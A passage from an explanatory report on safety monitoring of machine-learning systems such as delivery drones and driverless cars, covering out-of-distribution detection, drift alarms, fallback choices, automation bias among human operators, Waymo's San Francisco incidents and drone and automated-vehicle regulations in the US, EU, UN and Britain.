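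The theory fits the benchmark results, in which detectors do well on far sets and badly on near ones. For the drone, a whole image of a snowy landscape is probably far from the summer footage, but the small patch where it would land may be very near. Fang, Li and colleagues extended their work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), where they obtained similar results for AUROC and advised against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

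### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An unusual input does not always cause an error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs for a network that recognises ten kinds of object. At a moderate setting, its accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, to 80%. A detector that flagged all these photographs would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also made mistakes on the original photographs, and even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss those.

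Guérin and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, which is closer to what an operator cares about. Applying it still requires examples. To find out whether a monitor catches the drone's mistakes over snow, the manufacturer needs pictures of snow with the correct answers.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The usual scores measure whether the network's features are unusual or its answer is uncertain, and neither is the same as being outside the training data. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features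 that separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong for inputs very unlike the training data, given that one detector missed only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs. But a developer should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the surroundings are familiar.

A system can use several monitors to detect different problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* proposes separate monitors for the stated operating conditions, for unfamiliar inputs within those conditions, and for abnormal behaviour of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) adds a check of the network's internal representation of the scene. If the features that normally support an estimate are missing, the system discards the estimate, even if the image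 looks ordinary and the network reports high confidence.

### Monitoring for gradual drift

Some changes are too slow to make any single input look strange. Lenses get scratched, trees grow towards the power line, and a new line has fewer cracked insulators than an old one. Hodge and colleagues describe monitors that track such changes across many inputs. One method is statistical process control, which comes from factories and raises an alarm when a running count leaves its normal range.

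A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if the operator counts them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the drone's detector should flag about 50 of every 1,000 normal images. If the images were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7, so a count above 71 would be very unlikely by chance. If the count rises to 80 one month, that suggests something has changed, although nobody could tell which of the 80 alarms are real. But images from one flight resemble each other, so the company would have to base the limit on the variation between past flights.

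The same method would have exposed the label shift in the insulator example. The crack detector flagged 22% of insulators on the old line and would flag about 6% on the new one. A maintenance manager would notice the drop at once, but a detector that had stopped recognising cracks could produce the same drop. Somebody has to inspect a sample of insulators to find out which has happened. Detecting a concept shift also requires people to provide correct answers.

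A monitor that compares each month with the previous one can miss a change that builds up over two years, because every step is small. Comparing each month with the training data avoids this. Hodge and colleagues say that when the company accepts a change as permanent, it must also update the ODD and the safety documents that depend on it.

### What happens after an alarm

Müller and Hein mention three possible responses to an unusual input: prompt a person to intervene, move to a safe state, or withhold the prediction. Withholding works for a program that reads X-rays, because a doctor can read the image instead, but a moving vehicle still has to act before a person can take over.

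Handing control to the driver takes time. If the driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in that time. A handover therefore works better for limits the system can detect in advance, such as sunset or the end of a mapped road, than for a sudden bank of fog.

Slowing down gives the drone more time to react. At 65 km/h, it takes about eight seconds to cover the same 150 metres, and its braking distance falls to roughly a quarter. Slowing down also costs little enough to be a sensible response to an alarm that is probably false. Suppose an unusual image would always lead to €10,000 of damage unless the drone reacted. If 1.9% of alarms are real, reacting to an alarm saves €190 on average. That justifies slowing down for a minute, but not an emergency landing in a field, which costs €400 in lost time and recovery.

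Stopping is often the safest choice for a shuttle on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous on a level crossing, in a tunnel or on a motorway in fog, where the driver behind may not see the shuttle in time. A shared cause can also stop many vehicles at once. If fog triggers the same alarm in every shuttle in town, several may stop outside the hospital and block ambulances. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a Patriot battery that shut itself down would have left the air base undefended.

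The developer therefore has to choose the fallback for each situation in advance and check that it does not rely on the part that has failed. Landing is a poor fallback for the drone over snow, because the software that selects a landing place is the unreliable part. The drone would do better to fly back along its recorded route to the spot where the employee launched it, since she has seen that the ground there is solid. It needs a working position signal and enough charge to get back, so it has to turn back earlier in January than in June.

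## What a human operator can check before and during use

The drone can safely use its launch site as a fallback because the employee has seen that the ground there is solid. Operators often know things like this that the machine's sensors don't measure. But experiments show that people often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they can see evidence against it.

### What the operator can see and what she has to learn from others

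On the January morning, the employee could see the snow, the type of road under the power line and whether people were walking there. She could not see the temperature range in which engineers had tested the drone, the software version they had used, or that all the training footage came from summer, but the manufacturer could have told her.

The employee could not have learned some facts by asking, because nobody knew them. Suppose the software had also learned to treat a certain shade of green as safe because most of the lawns in the footage were flat. The manufacturer would not know this until someone tested for it or a drone landed on a pond covered in algae.

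What an operator can check depends partly on what the manufacturer reports and where the operator is. A manufacturer can count the training images that show snow and print the number in the manual. An operator who flies a drone from an office 200 kilometres away sees only what its camera shows, so somebody on site has to tell her about everything else.

### A checklist for the drone

Suppose the grid company gives the employee this checklist, which may differ from what the law requires of drone pilots:

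| Check before take-off | What she needs from others | Failure it could catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for snow, ice or floodwater along the line | A list of tested ground conditions | The landing on the snowy greenhouse | A landing on a surface nobody thought to list |
| Read the thermometer | The tested temperature range | A battery that drains early in the cold | A worn battery on a warm day |
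| Compare the software version with the tested one | The version number in the test report | New behaviour after an untested update | A flaw that the tests did not reveal |
| Compare the position on the screen with a landmark | Nothing | A position that is already 80 metres off | Spoofing that starts after take-off |
| Clean the lens and read the repair log | A complete log | Dirt, or a new sensor that nobody tested | A fault that the last user did not report |
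| Call the control room about the route | Somebody who knows the area | A new crane or a village fair under the line | Anything that changes during the flight |

The first check would have prevented the accident only if the manual had said that nobody had tested the drone over snow. If the manual didn't mention snow, the company could still tell its staff to treat every unlisted condition as untested. That rule would have grounded the drone in January, but taken literally it would also forbid flying over a freshly painted barn. The employee would therefore have to judge which unlisted conditions matter, which even the developers find difficult.

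The checklist also would not reveal the label shift that makes most of the drone's alarms about cracked insulators false on a new line.

### Local events, recent damage and new tactics

The strongest reason for a human check is that people learn about changes before they appear in any map or dataset. A maintenance worker may know that last night's storm bent a pylon. A shuttle dispatcher may have read that a marathon will close the road to the hospital on Sunday. A soldier may hear from a neighbouring unit that the enemy has started putting heaters in its decoy tanks. A person with this information can cancel the mission beforehand. An out-of-distribution detector can react only once the system meets the new condition, and it may not recognise the decoy at all.

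A planned event can cause trouble if nobody prepares the system for it. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio park stranded dozens of Waymo's driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside. The city knew the date and place in advance. The mayor later asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

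Roadworks are another example, because a road crew knows the night before where it will place the cones. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

People can also be wrong about what is happening around them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

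A remote operator lacks much of the local knowledge that a person at the scene would have. In Austin, a Waymo car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the first vehicle to do so according to the NTSB, when a remote worker in Michigan wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. That answer led the car to proceed. Waymo has said that its software can reject such advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that it did not do so in this case.

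### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier research and found both kinds among experts as well as beginners.

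*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, presents a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

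Part of that gap may reflect help from good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate experiment with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached with no advice. A real product would also probably be wrong less than 30% of the time, but this may not make its users more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

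How often people catch an error depends heavily on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. An employee flying a drone with its manual open beside her might likewise notice that the drone is off course but miss that the flight breaks one of the limits in the manual.

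Some of these results may overstate the problem for people at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent in the studies where experts did something close to their real job. The radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, though, so expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent automation bias.

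Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for people of similar age and education in nine countries. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores. As a share of all analysed trials with AI advice, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

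The study cannot show that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77% right in the practice round, against 52% for the public, and they took the survey three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This may overstate people's distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have included people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change.

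### Monitoring during use

Once the drone is in the air, the employee goes from working through a list to waiting for something that rarely happens, often while doing other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this. An employee who fills in the inspection report during the flight is therefore likely to monitor the drone less well than one who only watches it, even if she has made hundreds of flights.

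After noticing a problem, an operator still needs time to understand it and take control. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, people under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but they may take over before they understand the situation. The first Lion Air crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening.

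The connection is rarely the slowest part of a remote worker's response. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The worker still has to be available, look at the scene, understand it and answer.

Many users also have only a vague idea of how these systems work. Kahn and colleagues asked two factual questions about AI. Of the 236 cadets, 33 (14%) answered both correctly, compared with only 25 of the 9,000 adults in the original public survey. More of the young people in the public sample agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets were slightly more likely to disagree. These questions were about AI in general, so they don't measure whether a trained operator knows the limits of a particular machine.

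### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, the software first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the power outage in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 3 p.m., the company began bringing some cars back because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, and remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended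 its ride service and started parking its cars or calling them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as those caused by dark signals. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, seems to have confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

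At a city hearing in March, officials said that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA. The director of the city's emergency department testified that it called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

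A small team can assist a large fleet only if few cars need help at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 20 a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars wait only seconds. If a power cut raises demand by less than 40%, to 25 requests a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to send a request will wait about five minutes. Stuck cars can also trap others, which may then need help too.

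The human check failed here for much the same reason that three airspeed probes failed together on Air France 447. A single cause made many cars uncertain, and their many requests overloaded the people who were supposed to resolve the uncertainty. Each worker may have answered every request correctly. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman, the safety engineer who commented on the school bus violations, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than of software.

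The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected the same weakness soon after the power cut. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that companies may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and notes that some cars were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote workers treat every car separately.

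Outsiders cannot easily judge how many remote workers would be enough. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often remote workers step in, and at the March hearing Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking a region lets a person who learns of a power cut inform every car at once, instead of leaving remote workers to confirm it one intersection at a time. But a mistake would also reach every car, so if somebody marked the wrong district, the cars there might drive through signals less cautiously than they should.

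### Training, displays and the authority to refuse

Together, the results for cadets, experienced radiologists and radiology residents suggest that employers can use training to reduce automation bias, but not to remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent the bias. More recently, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reported a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among those with more training. The sample was small, the residents read written case descriptions rather than scans, and the more advanced residents may also have differed in other ways.

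Training may also help people use information about testing. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still being tested (4.6%). In the public sample, the rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). This supports telling operators what the developer has tested, provided they also learn how to use that information.

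Better displays can help too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people review court filings and provides citations they can check. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's answer do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. This may be because an explanation can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check, as a citation does. For the drone, a close-up of the proposed landing place would probably help the employee more than a message that the software is 97% confident.

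Other remedies have less support. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from showing new users some of a system's mistakes, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. Participants did no better after starting with three wrong suggestions than after starting with three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either, though it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

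A check before launch is of little use if the operator cannot act on the result. Smith writes that local officials are often among the best informed about driverless cars but the least empowered. In San Francisco, answering one car's request did not let a remote worker take the fleet off the road, and Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. Stopping at noon would have been hard to justify because the cars were still handling the conditions, but the new alert should give managers a reason to act sooner.

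The effort required to refuse also affects how often people do it. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A grid company that requires a written report for every cancelled flight, but not for every completed one, can expect its operators to cancel fewer flights and to go ahead with some that end in an accident.

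## Rules for drone pilots and automated road vehicles

An American drone pilot has a legal duty to consider the weather before take-off. UN rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways require the car to keep the system from being switched on when the weather is unsuitable. Most cars with driver assistance fit neither model, and American accident investigators and Tesla have disagreed since 2017 about who should check the conditions in these cars.

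### What a drone pilot must check

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 107.49 Preflight familiarization, inspection, and actions for aircraft operation* (2024) sets out this duty. Before a flight, the remote pilot in command must assess the operating environment and consider the risks to nearby people and property, on the ground and in the air. The assessment must cover local weather, airspace restrictions, the location of people and property, and other hazards on the ground. The pilot must also brief everyone taking part, confirm that the control links work, make sure the drone has enough power for the intended flight, and secure anything it carries.

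Suppose the grid company's employee makes her January flight under this rule. She has to consider the snow, but only as a risk to people and property. The rule doesn't require her to compare it with the conditions in which the manufacturer trained the drone. She might note the greenhouse as something to avoid, but she would have no reason to expect the drone to select it as a landing site. The requirement about power is more relevant to what went wrong, because the cold drained the battery early. If she had allowed for the temperature, the drone might have flown home without needing to select a landing site.

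A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 107.15 Condition for safe operation*, requires the pilot to check before each flight that the drone is in a condition for safe operation. It also forbids continuing a flight once the pilot knows, or has reason to know, that the drone is no longer in that condition. The wording seems to be about the state of the aircraft, such as a cracked propeller, though one could argue that it also covers a drone flying over snow with software that was never trained on it. Even then, a pilot who doesn't know the software was trained on summer footage has no reason to know of the problem. The FAA issued both rules in 2016 for small drones that a pilot keeps in sight, and it probably wasn't considering software that learns where to land.

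The European Commission's drone regulation puts low-risk flights into an "open" category, which requires no permission but sets limits such as a maximum height of 120 metres. Riskier flights belong to the "specific" category, and before each one the pilot must make sure that the surroundings fit the authorised or declared limits. Those limits give the pilot a written standard to compare the surroundings with, which the American rule mostly lacks.

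The quality of the check then depends on how the limits were set. A company that applies for an authorisation has to submit a risk assessment. Under Article 11 of the regulation, this must describe the operating environment and the drone's technical features, including its performance in the conditions of the planned flights. A grid company that wants to fly in winter therefore has to state how the drone performs in winter, and it would naturally ask the manufacturer. This step is probably the best chance in the procedure to discover the summer footage. But the company could copy the manual's promise of year-round inspection into its application, and the authority might accept it.

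EASA's summary of the pilot's duties includes flying the drone according to the manufacturer's user manual. Britain kept most of the EU text after leaving the union, and *UAS.SPEC.060 Responsibilities of the remote pilot*, published by the British aviation regulator, the CAA, similarly requires pilots to be familiar with the manufacturer's instructions. The CAA's guidance on the pre-flight check, *AMC1 UAS.SPEC.060(2)(c) Responsibilities of the Remote Pilot*, also requires the pilot to ensure that the drone complies with the manufacturer's instructions and limitations, and that it has enough energy for the planned flight plus a reserve for unpredictable events. For autonomous flights, the guidance assigns this task to the company.

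The duty to follow the manual would not have kept the drone from flying in January, because according to the manual it could do inspections all year. EASA also advises pilots to land immediately if they have any doubts about the operation. That is sensible for most drones, but could be bad advice for this one over snow unless the employee picks the landing place herself.

### Who decides at each level of driving automation

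SAE International's J3016 defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 1 feature controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), but needs a person who will take over when asked. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could.

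| Level | Who judges whether the conditions are suitable | What happens when the conditions become unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver | The driver has to notice and take over |
| 3 | The system, which permits activation only inside its ODD | The system asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds |
| 4 | The system, as at Level 3 | The system brings the vehicle to a safe stop if nobody takes over |
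| 5 | The system, which has no ODD limits | The system stops only in conditions that would also defeat a human driver, such as a white-out |

At Levels 3 to 5, SAE still expects a driver or dispatcher to verify that the vehicle is ready for operation and to decide whether to engage the system. Its definition of the driving task also excludes choosing the destination and when to travel. The shuttle's dispatcher doesn't have to work out whether the rain exceeds 2.5 millimetres an hour, because the automated system should prevent the shuttle from starting in heavier rain. But she is still responsible for cancelling the trip if a marathon is going to close the road.

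SAE treats dispatching as a separate job from remote assistance, even when one person does both. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice when it gets stuck, and does not decide when trips begin. By this definition, the workers who answered requests about dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut were remote assistants.

At Level 3 the person does not have to watch the road but has to be "receptive". SAE compares this to responding to a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm. The person should also react to an obvious fault in the car, such as a burst tyre that pulls it to the left, even if the system gives no warning. SAE does not expect them to notice a less obvious fault, such as the glass having fallen out of a side mirror.

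SAE says that J3016 imposes no requirements and that its levels are technical rather than legal, so none of these duties come from it. The manufacturer decides a feature's level and ODD, and nobody can work out the level just by watching the car drive. This gives the manufacturer a good deal of influence over who has to check the conditions. If it sells a feature as Level 2, the driver has to check them, however well the software drives, but selling the same software as Level 3 moves that task to the software.

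These roles come from the 2021 edition. SAE may have revised them since, because a UN working group's agenda for December 2026 mentions a "J3016-2026", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 turns the Level 3 arrangement into law for automated lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment that applied from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must switch the system on deliberately, and the car may let this happen only if all of the following are true:

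- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and is available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check, has no fault that affects safety, and has a working data recorder.
- The weather and the state of the road allow it to operate.
- Pedestrians and cyclists may not use the road, and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

If one of these conditions is no longer met, the car generally has to prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the prompt. It also has to keep checking that the driver is available by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds.

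The regulation requires the manufacturer to have strategies, such as refusing to start, slowing down or handing control back, for conditions that shorten the range of the sensors. It does not specify how much rain is too much. The manufacturer describes its strategies, and the authority that approves the car assesses them. Germany approved the first system under the regulation, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021. Mercedes fitted a sensor in the wheel arch that detects water on the road. The hypothetical shuttle, whose speed rule depended on whether rain was falling, would have needed such a sensor to recognise a wet road after a shower.

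A driver who uses such a system may still have a duty under national law. Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required drivers to take back control without delay when the system signals them to. They must also do so if they recognise that the conditions for the system's intended use no longer exist, or if this is obvious from the circumstances. This explicit duty to notice a mismatch during use is much narrower than continuous supervision, because the same Act allows drivers to turn away from the traffic. For example, a driver reading email could hardly miss a snowstorm but might reasonably miss faded lane markings.

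The Council of the European Union listed Regulation 157 among many vehicle regulations up for amendment in June 2026. The more important vote that month was on a regulation with a much wider scope.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for a general regulation on automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the new regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

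Draft Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although headlines had already reported its adoption. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries have objected. It would take effect on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

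The regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). For a system that has learned from data, a safety case could work better than a fixed list of conditions. A regulator can ask why the manufacturer believes that the vehicle copes with snow and whether the evidence includes any driving in snow, whereas a list can only record that the manufacturer permits it. But the value of a safety case depends on whether its readers know enough to ask good questions, including about things that the manufacturer left out.

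GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists topics that the responsible working group has set aside for later, some of which bear directly on the environment check. One is a consistent way to describe an ODD. Without it, two manufacturers might state the same rain limit differently, and a bus company that runs both makes of shuttle would have to learn two systems. Remote assistance is also on the list, among the existing provisions that need improvement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in September 2026.

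The motoring federation FIA welcomed the vote, but its advocacy director called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the duties to named parties. A vehicle counts as self-driving in law only once the government has authorised it. To pass the authorisation test, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which its maker intends the feature. A car designed to drive itself only on dry motorways could therefore pass without being able to handle roundabouts. The safety principles behind the test must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

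The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for how the vehicle drives, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. It must ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the test after it is sold. Waymo's school bus violations, for example, apparently began with an update. Under the British scheme, a company in that position could not rely on the version it had originally submitted.

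The user-in-charge is a person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself. Suppose a man is reading a novel when his car exceeds the speed limit on the motorway. He commits no offence, because the Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. He is still responsible for other matters, such as insurance and the car's condition. If the car asks him to take over and he keeps reading, he loses the protection when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

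British law appears to require less of the person behind the wheel than German law does. A German driver has to act when it is obvious that the conditions no longer suit the system, even if the system has not issued a request to take over. The Law Commissions, which proposed the British scheme, thought it unfair to hold people responsible for events that the car had not alerted them to. Experiments on automation bias support the British view, since people who are not watching tend to notice problems late. The German rule works better in the rare case when the system has assessed the weather wrongly and the person happens to have looked up.

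For vehicles with nobody at the controls, the Act provides for a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. If the hospital shuttle ran in Britain, the dispatcher would work for such a company. The company would have to respond to a report of ice on the bridge, but the authorised entity would still be responsible if the shuttle drove onto the ice without slowing down.

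The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which should help drivers know when they are responsible for the checking.

Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027 and would allow small passenger services under separate permits from spring 2026. On that timetable, no company can hold a full authorisation yet.

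### Autopilot on unsuitable roads

The NTSB, the American accident investigator, has examined several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's main steering feature was for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but Tesla did not prevent drivers from using it elsewhere.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla advised against.

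In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to restrict their vehicles' automated systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". It also asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to develop a way to verify that the manufacturers had done so. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

In March 2019, another Tesla driver died when his Model 3 struck a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. This time the NTSB listed as contributing causes Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers impose such limits.

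Tesla told the investigators that operational design domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides which environment is acceptable. The other five manufacturers had replied formally to the 2017 recommendation, but in October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla still had not.

J3016 supports part of Tesla's argument. At Level 2, the driver decides when to use the feature, and SAE says that Level 3 and 4 features enforce their ODDs, "unlike" those at Levels 1 and 2. But SAE also states that features at Levels 1 to 4 all have limited ODDs, so a Level 2 system has limits, though it may lack a mechanism to enforce them. J3016 imposes no requirements, so it could not have settled whether Tesla should have added such a mechanism.

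In the drone case, more information would have helped the grid company's employee. The Florida drivers already had access to the relevant limit, which was in the manual, and they could see the junctions, so they probably needed a system that would not switch on on those roads. Such a restriction was feasible, because a car with a satellite receiver and a map can look up what kind of road it is on. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped, divided highways.

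Restricting a system to certain types of road does not make drivers attentive. In 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise, which works only on approved stretches of highway, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. A restriction also takes the feature away from careful drivers who use it well on other roads. It's hard to say how many crashes a restriction would cause or prevent, because manufacturers publish little data that would allow a fair comparison.

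### Recalls and investigations

NHTSA relied on its power over safety defects instead of adopting the verification method the NTSB had asked for. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, voluntary guidance from 2017, describes that power as covering unreasonable risks from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. It also explains that the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while the states regulate human drivers and the operation of vehicles. Driver assistance fits this division badly, because if a driver uses Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for, the states can treat that as bad driving and NHTSA can treat it as bad design.

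In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, which it later widened. It reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In another 145, almost a third of those analysed, the car left the road where there was little grip, for example on wet surfaces. A driver could often have seen these conditions beforehand.

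Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars. A software update made warnings more prominent and could suspend access to Autosteer, the steering feature, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but still let them use it there, which fell short of the NTSB's recommendation. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that crashes had continued, and that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

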